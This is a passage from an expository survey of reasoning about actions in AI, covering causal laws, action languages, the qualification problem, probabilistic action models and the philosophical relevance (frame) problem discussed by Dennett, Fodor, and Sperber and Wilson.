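direct effect:   up1
derivable:       up1, up2, open        the guess is correct

guess:           up1, ¬up2, ¬open
unchanged:       ¬open
direct effect:   up1
derivable:       up1, ¬open            ¬up2 is missing
```

If the law were an ordinary implication, the program could derive ¬up2 from up1 and ¬open, and the dropped latch would pass the test. McCain and Turner proved that with ordinary constraints their equation gives the same next states as Winslett's definition, so the improvement comes entirely from making the laws one-way.

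Here, a fact that stays the same needs no cause other than its persistence. Every change must follow from the direct effects and the causal laws. Turner (1998), in *Causal Action Theories and Satisfiability Planning*, summed up this view of inertia as the idea that things change only when they're made to.

### When a constraint blocks an action

A constraint can also make an action impossible. McCain and Turner used a simplified version of an example by Lin and Reiter, in which an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. Block 2 is yellow, and somebody wants to paint block 1 yellow. Minimal change implies that block 2 stops being yellow when block 1 is painted. The decree should instead imply that nobody can paint block 1 yellow while block 2 is yellow.

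Their rules can express either reading. Here yellow1 and yellow2 are the two colour fluents:

```
true ⇒ ¬(yellow1 ∧ yellow2)       produces an indirect effect
yellow1 ∧ yellow2 ⇒ false         blocks the action
```

Under the rule that starts from "true", the program can use the constraint to derive new facts. It derives ¬yellow2 from yellow1, so painting block 1 yellow changes the colour of block 2. The rule that ends in "false" can only reject states. If block 2 stays yellow, the new state is contradictory, and if it changes colour, the change has no cause. No next state is allowed, so the action is impossible.

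The same causal law can produce an indirect effect of one action and a precondition for another. The law for the spring made the suitcase open when the robot lifted latch 1. Now suppose both latches are up, the suitcase is open, and the robot tries to close the lid without touching the latches. The direct effect is ¬open, but if the latches stay up, the law implies open, which is a contradiction. Neither latch can drop instead, because nothing causes it to. The robot therefore cannot close the suitcase until it has lowered a latch, and the designer did not have to write that precondition.

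McCain and Turner's example of such a derived precondition is a law that not being alive causes not walking. Under this law, an action that kills someone also stops them walking, but no action can bring a dead person back to life by making them walk. If the law were an ordinary implication, an action could revive someone this way.

This treats only preconditions that follow from known laws. It does not help with a latch that jams for a reason nobody has described.

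### Action languages

Formulas with situations, fluents and causes are long, so researchers designed action languages, which describe actions in short statements whose meanings are fixed by definition. *Action Languages* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1998) collects the definitions of three such languages, A, B and C.

Suppose the parcel robot's parcel has a paper label taped to it. Two more fluents are needed: labelInStore, for the label's location, and taped, which is true while the tape holds. Language A has only one kind of statement, and the robot's original four actions take four lines:

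```
carry causes inStore if doorOpen
return causes ¬inStore if doorOpen
paint causes red
switchOn causes lampOn
```

The new state must contain all the effects whose conditions were true in the old state, and everything else in it must come from the old state. Inertia is thus part of the language's definition, and the designer never mentions it. However, language A cannot express a connection between fluents, so the designer has to describe the label separately for every action that moves the parcel:

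```
carry causes labelInStore if doorOpen, taped
return causes ¬labelInStore if doorOpen, taped
```

An action that throws the parcel through the window would need another such line. In language B, the designer can instead add two static laws, which connect fluents in the same state:

```
labelInStore if inStore, taped
¬labelInStore if ¬inStore, taped
```

These and the four original lines cover every action that moves the parcel, including any the designer adds later. Language B uses McCain and Turner's equation. When the robot carries the parcel in, the direct effect is inStore, taped persists, and the static law yields labelInStore. The tape can't come off and leave the label outside, because nothing causes it to come off. Minimal change with an ordinary constraint would have allowed that outcome.

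A description in any of these languages defines a transition diagram. Each node is a state that satisfies the static laws, and each arrow shows a possible result of an action. The suitcase has three fluents and therefore eight combinations of values, of which one violates the law about the spring, so its diagram has seven nodes. The robot now has six fluents and 64 combinations. Sixteen of them separate a taped label from its parcel, which leaves 48 states. Each of the four actions has exactly one result in each state, so six lines of language B define a diagram with 192 arrows. With the door open, the arrows for carrying and returning are as follows:

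| Tape | Parcel | Label | After carry | After return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | outside | outside | both inside | no change |
| on | inside | inside | no change | both outside |
| off | outside | outside | parcel inside, label outside | no change |
| off | outside | inside | both inside | no change |
| off | inside | outside | no change | both outside |
| off | inside | inside | no change | parcel outside, label inside |

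Giunchiglia and Lifschitz (1998), in *An Action Language Based on Causal Explanation*, introduced language C, in which the designer declares inertia for each fluent. The four lines about actions stay the same, and the rest becomes:

```
caused labelInStore if inStore ∧ taped
caused ¬labelInStore if ¬inStore ∧ taped
inertial inStore, ¬inStore, labelInStore, ¬labelInStore,
         taped, ¬taped, red, ¬red, lampOn, ¬lampOn,
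         doorOpen, ¬doorOpen
```

"Inertial taped" is short for "caused taped if taped after taped". If "taped" was true before the action and is still true afterwards, its persistence counts as its cause. A transition to a new state is possible only if everything true in that state has a cause under the laws that apply.

The extra lines are useful when a fluent does not persist. Suppose somebody fits the store's door with a spring that pulls it shut. The designer removes doorOpen and ¬doorOpen from the inertial list and writes:

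```
default ¬doorOpen
open causes doorOpen
```

The door now needs a cause to be open but not to be shut, so it is open just after the robot opens it and shut again after the next action, unless that action is to open it again. Language C also allows several actions at once. For example, if both latches of the suitcase are down and the robot lifts them together, the suitcase opens.

### Computing the answers

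To predict or plan, a program can translate the description into an answer set program and run a solver on it. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Common Core of Action Languages B and C* (2012), give translations for language B and for a large part of C. For the label, the important rules of the B translation are these, where 0 is the time before the action and 1 the time after it:

```
inStore(1) ← carry(0), doorOpen(0)
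labelInStore(t) ← inStore(t), taped(t)
¬labelInStore(1) ← ¬labelInStore(0), not labelInStore(1)
```

The last line is the persistence rule described earlier, applied to a false fluent. If the robot carries the parcel in through the open door, the solver derives inStore(1) from that action and taped(1) by persistence. These two facts imply labelInStore(1), which blocks the rule that would otherwise have kept the label outside.

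Lin's 2003 system compiles effect axioms and causal rules in advance into ordinary successor state axioms and add and delete lists, which an existing planner can use. One of his motivating examples is a large program written in C (the programming language, not the action language). Listing how a change to one pointer affects all the others is hard, but the effects follow from the short rule that pointers to the same memory location have the same value.

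For each action, his system writes an equation for every fluent that may mention other fluents *after* the action, and then solves the equations. If carrying requires an open door, the equation for the label reduces to this:

```
labelInStore after carry ↔ taped before ∨ labelInStore before
```

The worst cases are computationally hard, and the system needs a finite list of objects. Turner got encouraging results on planning by translating causal descriptions into formulas for a satisfiability solver. He solved large block-stacking and delivery problems in times comparable to those of Kautz and Selman's planner, which did not use causal laws.

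### Cycles, delays and missing laws

Causal laws can give unintended results when they form a cycle. Suppose the robot can also pull on the label, which drags the parcel along. The designer adds laws in the other direction, so that a taped label in the store causes the parcel to be there too. In language B this works as intended. In language C, the parcel and the label may now jump into the store while the robot does nothing, because once both are there, each one's location counts as the cause of the other's.

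The translations show where the languages differ. A rule for language B requires the solver to derive that the parcel is in the store before it can draw a conclusion about the label. The corresponding rule for language C requires only that the solver has not derived the opposite:

```
B:   labelInStore(t) ← inStore(t), taped(t)
C:   labelInStore(t) ← not ¬inStore(t), not ¬taped(t)
```

Gelfond and Lifschitz proved that a description in B and its direct translation into C define the same diagram if the static laws contain no cycles. In C, the designer can repair the example with a single law: while the tape holds, the parcel is in the store if and only if the label is. This law links the two locations but doesn't let either one bring about the other without an independent cause.

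Effects that unfold over time are harder to handle, because these accounts compare only the states before and after an action. Thielscher changed his circuit so that switch 1 feeds both the lamp and the relay, and added a detector that stays on once it has registered light. Switches 2 and 3 start closed. When somebody closes switch 1, the relay pulls switch 2 open, so the lamp ends up dark, but it may have flashed first and set off the detector.

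Minimal change rules out the outcome in which the detector is on, because that outcome includes every change in the other outcome plus one more. McCain and Turner's equation also rules it out, because the lamp is dark in the new state and so cannot be what turned the detector on. Thielscher's method allows both outcomes because it applies causal rules one at a time, in any order. If the lamp's rule is applied first, the lamp sets off the detector before the relay cuts the power. If the relay's rule is applied first, the lamp never lights, so the detector stays off.

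The modeler still has to decide where one step ends. In another of Thielscher's examples, flipping a switch darkens a room, a person stumbles over a chair, the chair hits a television, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm. He suggested that a single step should cover everything that happens until someone can intervene, for instance by catching the chair.

In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak examined the main approaches that attach causation to fluents and reported that all of them fail when an action's effects are both indirect and indeterminate.

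All of these methods also depend on a designer who knows the causal laws. Thielscher reduced the work by requiring the designer to specify only which fluents can influence which others. Given that each latch can influence the lid, his procedure turns the suitcase constraint into two rules: lifting either latch opens the suitcase if the other latch is up. But the designer must still supply the direction of influence, and the methods do not detect missing laws. Without the law about the tape, for example, the program concludes that the label stayed outside.

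A program also can't learn the direction of causation just by observing which states occur. A long record of the suitcase's states, without the actions taken on it, would never include a closed suitcase with both latches up. That record is equally consistent with a spring that opens the lid when both latches are up and a mechanism that pushes one latch down when the lid is closed. Someone has to lift a latch and see what happens to find out which is present.

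## When an action fails to have its expected effect

Causal laws describe what an action does when it works. If a latch jams for a reason that no law mentions, a robot that relies on the laws will expect an open suitcase and find a closed one. This is the qualification problem. *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) illustrates it with the boat from the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Anyone who solves the puzzle relies on the common knowledge that people can cross a river by boat. As a strict rule this is false, because a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. Someone can add conditions about leaks and oars to the rule, but a critic can then demand another, that no passing hawk has dropped cow dung into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

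McCarthy wanted a rule that people can use the boat to cross "unless something prevents it", without a list of the things that might. A program with such a rule still has to prove, or at least conjecture, that nothing prevents the crossing. He suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, so a good solution to the qualification problem might solve both, but he had not fully worked out how.

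The best-known example is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit it to McCarthy too. Turning the key starts the car only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact and the tailpipe is clear. Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties: the program's vocabulary may be too poor to express every obstacle, there may be too many obstacles to write down, and checking them all before every drive may take too long. Their method deals only with the last two.

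### Actions that are impossible and actions that go wrong

If the robot's parcel is frozen to the ground, the robot can't carry it. If the parcel is slippery, the robot can pick it up but may drop it on the way. In *The Qualification Problem*, Thielscher calls an obstacle a strong qualification if it makes the action physically impossible, and a weak qualification if the agent can perform the action but doesn't get the usual result.

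The two belong in different formulas. Ice is a condition on performing the action, and slipperiness is a condition on its effect:

```
possible(carry, s) ↔ doorOpen(s) ∧ ¬frozen(s)
possible(carry, s) ∧ ¬slippery(s) → inStore(result(carry, s))
```

The difference affects what the robot should believe after a failure. A frozen parcel is still where it was, but a dropped one has moved and may be lying in the doorway.

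### Listing the preconditions

The simplest method is to list the important preconditions and treat the list as complete, as STRIPS, PDDL and Reiter's precondition axioms do. For carrying, the only precondition listed was that the door is open.

Suppose the door is open, the robot tries to carry the parcel, and the parcel doesn't move because of the ice. The observation that carrying was impossible contradicts the axiom. The program cannot conclude that something unusual happened, because the axiom allows no exceptions.

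A longer list creates a different problem, because the program must prove that every listed obstacle is absent, as it had to for the tub of white paint. Thielscher points out that even a driver who checks the tailpipe can't be certain it will stay clear during the walk to the driver's seat. Planners that treat missing facts as false don't need such proofs, but they still have to check every listed condition before every action, and an obstacle missing from the list still leads to a contradiction.

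### Checking the result against general laws

Many obstacles follow from a few general laws, and Ginsberg and Smith used this to shorten the list. In their examples, a robot moves blocks, and two blocks can't be in the same place. The destination doesn't always have to be empty before a move. If a rod joins block A to block B, moving A to B's place pushes B out of the way. But the move fails if block C is standing where B would have to go. A correct precondition would therefore have to account for every indirect effect of the move.

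They instead attach to each action the laws that can block it. The program computes the result of the action as if those laws did not exist, including the indirect effects that follow from other laws. It then checks the result against the laws it ignored. If the result violates one, the action is impossible and the program leaves the state unchanged. For moving a block, the only such law is that two blocks can't be in the same place:

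| Attempted move | Result when the program ignores the law | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A onto B, with C already on B | A and C are both on B | impossible |
| A to B's place, with a rod joining A and B | B has moved along and A is in its old place | possible |
| The same, with C next in line | B and C are in the same place | impossible |
| A halfway to B, with a pulley that draws B towards A | A and B are both at the halfway point | impossible |

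Ginsberg and Smith showed that this check takes essentially no extra time when the action is possible, because the program finds any conflicts while it computes the result. When a fact such as C's position prevents the action, the check also identifies that fact.

The designer still has to decide which laws can block which actions, since the same law can either block an action or produce an indirect effect. For example, an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, but this law doesn't determine whether a car with a potato in its exhaust fails to start or blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remarked that a potato in an exhaust nozzle surely wouldn't stop the space shuttle from taking off.

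Some obstacles also don't follow from any law in the description. For example, a bookcase may be too heavy for the robot to move. Ginsberg and Smith thought such cases were rare, because the designer could add a law that heavy objects can't be moved. But that law is a precondition written as a law, and somebody still has to think of it.

### Assuming that nothing abnormal is in the way

McCarthy proposed assuming that no obstacle exists unless there is evidence of one. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000) report in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints* that he first used a predicate *prevents*, which relates a reason, an action and a state. For example, if a block is too heavy, its weight prevents the robot from moving it. McCarthy minimized this predicate by circumscription, and later used the abnormality predicate ab for the same purpose.

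In the style of Thielscher's axioms, the parcel robot needs two kinds of abnormality:

```
possible(carry, s) ↔ doorOpen(s) ∧ ¬ab(parcel, s) ∧ ¬ab(gripper, s)
frozen(s) → ab(parcel, s)
```

Here ab(parcel, s) means that something unusual makes the parcel immovable, and ab(gripper, s) means that something is wrong with the robot's gripper. Neither needs a complete list of causes. The designer can add ice as a cause now and spilled glue later without changing the first formula. If the program has no information about ice, it assumes that the parcel is not frozen and that the robot can carry it. If it is told that the parcel is frozen, it withdraws that conclusion. If it is told only that the robot failed with the door open, it infers without contradiction that either the parcel or the gripper is abnormal.

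This works until one action creates an obstacle to another. Lifschitz discovered the problem in 1987, and Thielscher illustrates it with a robot that can glue a block to a table. The block is on the table, the robot has glue, and all the ordinary preconditions hold. Leaving those out, the axioms are:

```
1. possible(move, s) ↔ ¬ab(block, s) ∧ ¬ab(gripper, s)
2. possible(glueDown, s) ↔ ¬ab(block, s) ∧ ¬ab(gripper, s)
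                           ∧ ¬ab(glue, s)
3. possible(glueDown, s) → glued(result(glueDown, s))
4. glued(s) → ab(block, s)
```

Nothing suggests trouble in S0, so the robot should be able to move the block or glue it down. In S1, the situation after the gluing, the block should be stuck, so the robot should no longer be able to move it.

Circumscription does not give these results. If nothing is abnormal in S0, the gluing works by axioms 2 and 3, and axiom 4 makes the block abnormal in S1. Every model therefore contains at least one abnormality, but it need not be this one. The program can avoid the abnormality in S1 by assuming that the gluing failed:

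| | Only abnormality | In S0 | In S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | ab(block, S1) | robot can move the block or glue it down | block is stuck |
| Stuck from the start | ab(block, S0) | robot can do neither | robot can move the block |
| Broken gripper | ab(gripper, S0) | robot can do neither | robot can move the block |
| Bad glue | ab(glue, S0) | robot can only move the block | robot can move the block |

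Each model has a single abnormality and no set of abnormalities contains another, so all four are minimal. The last three are called anomalous models. No single action is possible in all four, so the program can't conclude that the robot can do anything, and Thielscher describes the robot as paralysed. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) gives a version with the car. Someone tries to put a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. In the anomalous model, the potato is too heavy to lift, so the engine starts.

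The mistake resembles the one in the Yale shooting problem, where the gun becomes unloaded without explanation and Fred survives. Preferring models in which things go wrong as late as possible would select the intended model here too, but Thielscher notes that this preference fails when information is incomplete or an action's result is uncertain.

### Minimizing only uncaused abnormality

In the intended model, the glue explains why the block is stuck, but nothing explains the abnormalities in the other three. Thielscher's repair minimizes only abnormalities that have no known cause.

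He treats abnormality as a fluent, so actions can change it, and it persists when nothing does. Axiom 4 becomes a causal law by which gluing a block down makes it immovable, and another law removes this abnormality if someone frees the block. In the notation used earlier for Reiter's defaults, the assumption of normality has two main parts:

```
: M ¬ab(x, S0)            : M ¬outsideCause(x, s)
--------------            -----------------------
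  ¬ab(x, S0)                ¬outsideCause(x, s)
```

The default on the left is that nothing is abnormal at the start. The default on the right is that no abnormality arises later from a cause other than the agent's actions, such as a stranger putting a potato in the car's tailpipe.

In the glue example, the program can apply both defaults everywhere. The block, gripper and glue are normal in S0, so the robot can glue the block down. The causal law then makes the block immovable in S1. This conflicts with neither default, because the abnormality was not there at the start and did not come from outside. Assuming a broken gripper would mean giving up a default for no reason. The theory therefore has one extension, in which the robot can move the block before the gluing but not after. If the robot works on other blocks and then comes back, the glued block is still stuck.

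The repair also works for actions with uncertain results. If the robot exposes its glue to the air, the glue may dry out. The defaults do not rule this out, because drying is a possible effect of the robot's own action, so the program no longer concludes that the glue is usable. A robot that needs the glue later therefore has a reason to keep it covered.

Thielscher's repair, like the methods for indirect effects, cannot make up for a missing causal law, such as the one that connects glue with immovability. He also acknowledges that he has solved only the problem of representing obstacles. A practical agent should be able to act without considering them all, unless something it knows suggests one is present.

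### Obstacles that suspend a default

Kvarnström and Doherty give each action its own fluent, which is true when nothing blocks the action. The fluent is true by default at every moment instead of persisting from one moment to the next, and rules called fluent dependency constraints can make exceptions. These are a kind of causal law that can also connect different times.

Their main example has three businessmen who want to board a plane to Stockholm. Boris is carrying a gun. Dimiter is afraid of flying and has been drinking vodka. Erik is sober and unarmed. A gun makes boarding impossible, whereas a drunk passenger may or may not get on. In simplified form:

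```
default canBoard
hasGun ⇒ ¬canBoard
drunk ⇒ canBoard may be true or false
```

The program concludes that Erik boards and Boris does not, and it leaves open whether Dimiter does. A program that simply minimized obstacles would conclude that Dimiter boards, because nothing in the story proves that anyone stops him. In this program, the rule about drinking suspends the default without replacing it. If Boris gets rid of the gun, canBoard becomes true again without any further rule.

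Exceptions can have exceptions. If security officers may carry guns on board, the designer can give the gun rule its own default fluent, gunsForbidden, and add a rule that makes it false for officers. The method can also handle several agents acting at once. Suppose two people can't board at the same moment, but both try. Ginsberg and Smith's check would show that the combined result violates a law, but not whose attempt fails. Kvarnström and Doherty add a fluent that names the one person who can board at that moment, and a rule that stops everyone else from boarding.

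Kvarnström and Doherty also argue that some standard examples are not about failure. Under the emperor's decree described earlier, painting a second block yellow counted as impossible, but a robot that tried it would presumably succeed and break the rule. They suggest letting the action succeed and making a "fault" fluent true. A planner can then avoid faults, and the program still correctly predicts what happens if a robot disobeys.

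Their method does not explain surprises. If someone observes that Erik never got on the plane, the observation contradicts the description, because no rule suspended his default. In this respect it is weaker than Thielscher's method, which would let us infer some unknown obstacle.

Vo and Foo also object that the method blocks a whole action when only one of its effects may fail. For example, shooting someone who wears a bullet-proof jacket still makes a noise and empties the gun. Kvarnström and Doherty can represent this because they also attach such fluents to single effects. In one example, closing a switch normally lights a bulb, and loose wiring keeps the bulb from lighting but doesn't keep the switch from closing. The designer must still decide in advance which effects can fail separately.

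### Giving each outcome a probability

A designer could instead specify that carrying has two possible results, success and failure. Vo and Foo object that the program could then no longer infer that the robot normally succeeds. Assigning a probability to each result restores this information.

Bacchus and colleagues do this in the situation calculus. As described earlier, they represent an uncertain action as a family of actions with definite results, and the agent can't tell which of them occurred. They then add a likelihood for each member of the family. For a robot that delivers the parcel on 98% of its attempts, these are:

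```
likelihood(carryWorks, s) = 0.98
likelihood(carryFails, s) = 0.02
```

Every situation the robot considers possible has a weight. After an action, the weight of each new situation is the weight of the old one multiplied by the likelihood of the action that led to the new one. The robot's degree of belief in a sentence is the total weight of the situations where it is true, divided by the total weight of all the situations. Likelihoods can depend on circumstances. In one example, the typical error in a robot's movement is 0.5 on a normal floor and 2.4 on a slippery one.

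Sensing updates the weights in the same way. Suppose the robot has a camera that reports correctly 95% of the time whether the parcel is in the store, and that its errors are independent. The robot carries the parcel, and the camera then reports twice that the parcel is outside:

| | After carrying | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, parcel in store | 0.98 | 0.049 | 0.00245 |
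| Weight, parcel outside | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.01805 |
| Belief that it is in the store | 98% | 72% | 12% |

After one report, the robot should still think that the parcel is probably in the store, because the camera makes mistakes more often than the robot drops parcels. After two reports, it should go back and look for the parcel.

Sensing has preconditions too. Bacchus and colleagues describe an agent that can see whether there is a book in the room only if the light is on. At first, it considers all four combinations of book and light equally likely. If someone told it there was a book, its degree of belief that the light was on would remain one half. But if it sees the book, it should be certain that the light is on.

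Probabilities also show how small risks add up over a plan. If each of 20 steps works 98% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is:

```
0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67
```

If each step of a robot's plan has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others, a 20-step plan works about 67% of the time and a 200-step plan less than 2% of the time. A program that uses defaults assumes that every step succeeds, so it predicts that both plans will work. The 67% and 2% figures depend heavily on the failures being independent. If the 2% is instead the chance that the gripper was broken from the start, and nothing else goes wrong, the 20-step plan works 98% of the time.

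McCarthy and Hayes objected in 1969 that people don't have the numbers to assign probabilities. Their objection is weaker here, because nobody has to supply a probability for every sentence. The designer provides weights for the possible initial situations and likelihoods for the actions, and the program computes the probabilities of other sentences from these. This can still require a lot of numbers, because 30 yes-or-no fluents have over a billion combinations, and each needs an initial weight unless the designer can assume that some facts are independent.

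Some likelihoods are easy to obtain. If the robot drops 2% of its parcels in 1,000 attempts, that figure covers every cause at work in those attempts, including causes nobody identified, which no list of obstacles can do. But if the attempts took place in summer, the figure is a poor guide on an icy morning. To correct for ice, the program needs a likelihood that depends on it, so someone must have thought of ice and estimated its effect. The 1969 objection therefore still applies to rare causes such as ice.

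### Finding out what went wrong

An agent that relies on defaults will sometimes be wrong, so it has to monitor the execution of its plan. After an action, it compares what it observes with what it predicted. If they differ, it looks for a cause and makes a new plan from the actual state.

The agent first needs to know what a failed attempt left behind. Kvarnström and Doherty compared what different methods imply about the state after an agent tries an impossible action:

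| Method | State after the attempt |
|---|---|
| McCarthy's abnormality axioms | facts the action usually changes may have any value, and the rest persist |
| Lifschitz (1987), Shanahan, Ginsberg and Smith | nothing has changed |
| Lin and Reiter | every fact is undetermined |
| McCain and Turner | there is no next state |
| Thielscher (1996) | no statement is true, not even a tautology |
| Kvarnström and Doherty | nothing has changed, unless the designer specifies an effect |

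These differences hardly matter for planning, because a planner avoids impossible actions. But they matter a great deal for a robot that has just tugged at a frozen parcel, because under Lin and Reiter's axioms it would no longer be able to infer whether the lamp was on.

Thielscher's program finds the cause of a failure using the same defaults it uses for prediction. Suppose the robot unexpectedly can't move a block. The axioms imply that either the block or the gripper is abnormal, so the program has to give up one default but can keep the rest. This gives two possible explanations: the block is stuck, or the gripper is broken. The designer can rank the defaults to choose between them. Toy blocks are made to be movable, so the program should prefer the explanation that the gripper is broken. The choice affects the new plan, because the robot can use another block if the first is stuck but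 needs a repair if its gripper is broken.

Some failures are accidents that are unlikely to happen again. If the robot drops a block once, Thielscher's program assumes an accident and predicts that a second attempt will work. If the robot drops it again, the program infers that the block can't be transported, perhaps because it is slippery. The ranking must therefore compare sets of assumptions, so that one accident counts as more plausible than a slippery block but two accidents count as less plausible.

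Probabilities can justify such a ranking. Suppose accidents spoil 2% of attempts and one block in a thousand is so slippery that the robot always drops it. After one failure, the chance that the block is slippery is about 5%, and after two it is about 71%.

Retrying also makes long plans much more reliable. If the robot notices every failure and can repeat each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.04% of the time if the failures are independent. The 20-step plan then succeeds about 99% of the time instead of 67%. Retrying does not help when the cause is lasting, such as a flat battery, so the robot also has to diagnose failures.

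Sometimes none of the causes the program knows about can be right. For example, a driver checks that there is no potato in the tailpipe, waits a while, and then can't start the car. In his 1996 paper, Thielscher allowed for "miraculous" failures, which have no known cause and which the program assumes only as a last resort. Kvarnström and Doherty objected that the program could prove there was still no potato, although someone might have put one there during the wait. Thielscher's later version allows an unknown obstacle to arise from outside at any step. Martin and Thielscher implemented that approach in Flux, a programming language for agents, and used it to control robots.

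When an agent identifies a new obstacle, Kvarnström and Doherty suggest adding it to the action's description so that the agent won't attempt the action under the same conditions again. They noted in 2000 that there had been very little research on revising descriptions during execution.

A robot can notice a failure only in the facts it checks. If it only checks that the parcel is in the store after each delivery, it will miss a label that came off on the way. Checking every fact after every action would bring back the work the sleeping dog strategy avoids.

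## Relevance and the philosophers' frame problem

A robot that checks only some facts after each action has to choose which ones. Philosophers widened the frame problem to include this choice, and asked how an agent with many beliefs can tell which ones an action bears on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett raised a version of this question in 1978. In 1983 Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has started to act. This is the epistemological frame problem, or relevance problem for short.

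### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration is Dennett's story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. This gets the battery out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and comes out with it. R1 had recorded the bomb's location but did not infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb. A law that things on a wagon move with it would have prevented this failure to derive an indirect effect.

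The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before performing it. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. R1D1's deductions are correct, but nothing directs them towards the consequences that matter.

The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, labeling thousands of irrelevant implications, when the bomb goes off. R2D1 has to derive an implication before it can label it, so it does the labeling on top of the work R1D1 did. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky making the same point about logic, that axioms about relevance don't stop a program from proving unwanted theorems and also let it prove further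 theorems about how irrelevant those are.

The danger follows from three facts together: the wagon will move, the bomb is on it, and things on a wagon move with it. A robot with 10,000 facts on record has about 167 billion combinations of three to check, which would take nearly two days at a million combinations a second.

Dennett concluded that an agent must ignore most of what it knows, and do so without first examining it. People do this all the time. Someone who makes a turkey sandwich and carries it to an armchair relies on friction to keep the turkey between the slices, and on mayonnaise not dissolving knives, without thinking about either fact. But they would be surprised to find a beer glass glued to the shelf, so they must have been using some information about glasses and shelves.

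Dennett distinguished this problem from the old problem of induction, which is how to justify beliefs about the future from past experience, though some philosophers have treated the two as the same. Suppose R1D1 had the correct probability for every effect of its action, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon. Before the bomb went off, the robot would still have to find the probability that matters among countless others, such as the probability that the wheels make a noise or that the room contains no live elephants.

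### Is it the same problem?

Dennett knew that he was stretching the term "frame problem". Hayes called the broader problem "the whole pudding". In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) wanted to keep the old term for the narrow problem and liked Drew McDermott's name for the broader one, "the prediction problem". He considered the narrow problem essentially solved by nonmonotonic reasoning, a year before Hanks and McDermott presented the Yale shooting problem. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) quote Hayes's remark that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

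The complaint is fair as far as the logic goes. The answer set program for the shooting story correctly predicts Fred's death without judging what is relevant, because its designer had already reduced the story to two fluents. A better account of relevance would not have repaired Hanks and McDermott's axioms, and a robot could not use the repaired axioms to choose those two fluents.

### Fodor's argument from holism

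Fodor thought that the relevance problem threatened a whole theory of the mind, on which thinking is computation over sentence-like representations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything an agent believes may turn out to be relevant to anything else it has to decide.
2. How relevant a belief is depends on the agent's whole body of belief.
3. A computation over sentences is local, meaning that it responds only to the form of the sentences it is working on.
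4. Such a computation could therefore judge relevance reliably only by taking in the whole body of belief each time, which would take far too long.
5. People judge relevance fairly well and quickly, so their thinking is not, or not only, computation of this kind.

Suppose the parcel robot has recorded that today is Thursday. Normally the day has nothing to do with carrying a parcel. But if the robot has also recorded that cleaners wax the store's floor on Thursdays and that its wheels slip on wax, the day matters. The robot can't tell this from the sentence "Today is Thursday" alone, because the sentence's relevance depends on other sentences, which may be stored anywhere.

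Fodor supported the first premise by comparing everyday belief with science, where nobody can say in advance what evidence will bear on a theory. The third premise comes from the classical computational theory of mind. As Ludwig and Schneider (2008) explain it, that theory allows a mental process to use only the intrinsic properties of a representation, which don't depend on its relations to other representations. Fodor also considered a version that allows the use of relational properties, but held that it was incompatible with the classical architecture.

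In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) was pessimistic about research on general thought, which he contrasted with modules, specialised mental systems that can use only limited information. He thought psychologists might come to understand the modules, but that they had made "approximately no progress" on thought and the formation of beliefs, perhaps because these draw on information of every kind.

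One reply is that a program can have access to everything without examining all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine, which finds the pages containing both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second. A similar index would have saved R1, because looking up everything on record about the wagon would have turned up both the battery and the bomb.

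The index only helps, however, if the robot searches for the right keyword. In *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, Gryz (2013) changes the story so that it is −100°C outside the room, cold enough to freeze the bomb. This makes it safe to pull out the wagon, but a search for "wagon" does not return the temperature. The robot could search again for everything connected with bombs, and then for everything connected with those things, but it would soon be back to examining most of its records. Fast indexing weakens the claim that a large store of beliefs must be slow to use, but it doesn't explain how the agent works out what to look up.

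### Settling for less than all the evidence

McDermott pointed out that people make mistakes too. Novice chess players overlook consequences that they have enough information to foresee, so it is unreasonable to demand that a robot never miss one. An agent with limited time can be rational in a bounded sense if it uses that time well.

Sperber and Wilson develop this reply in detail. They doubt that anyone uses all the relevant evidence available, as Fodor had assumed rational thought does. Someone who invites Granny to dinner might remember that she likes Italian food and choose osso bucco, without recalling that she once complained about the quality of veal. The choice is reasonable even though the host overlooked relevant evidence.

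They define information as more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. For someone with a lottery ticket, "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500 or $1000", because more follows from it. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent statement that requires working out whether 49 is the square root of 2207.

Fodor had compared the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Sperber and Wilson answer that lines of thought compete for attention, and that effort shifts toward those still producing new conclusions. The mind needs only a rough sense of whether a line of thought is becoming more productive. They admit that this would cut off some promising thoughts too early and would make any one person very unlikely to make a great scientific discovery, which is consistent with how rare such discoveries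 are.

Fodor replied to appeals of this kind that a limit still has to be drawn somewhere. A designer who lets a robot consider only 100 facts before acting must still determine which 100, which is the original question. Sperber and Wilson answer that the agent should start with whatever comes to mind most easily. This works only if memory is organised so that useful facts come to mind together, as a snake brings to mind beliefs about snakes. They attribute that organisation to evolution and learning, and say they have no theory of memory of their own. Their account therefore explains how an agent can stop thinking at a sensible point, but mostly assumes that memory will supply the relevant facts.

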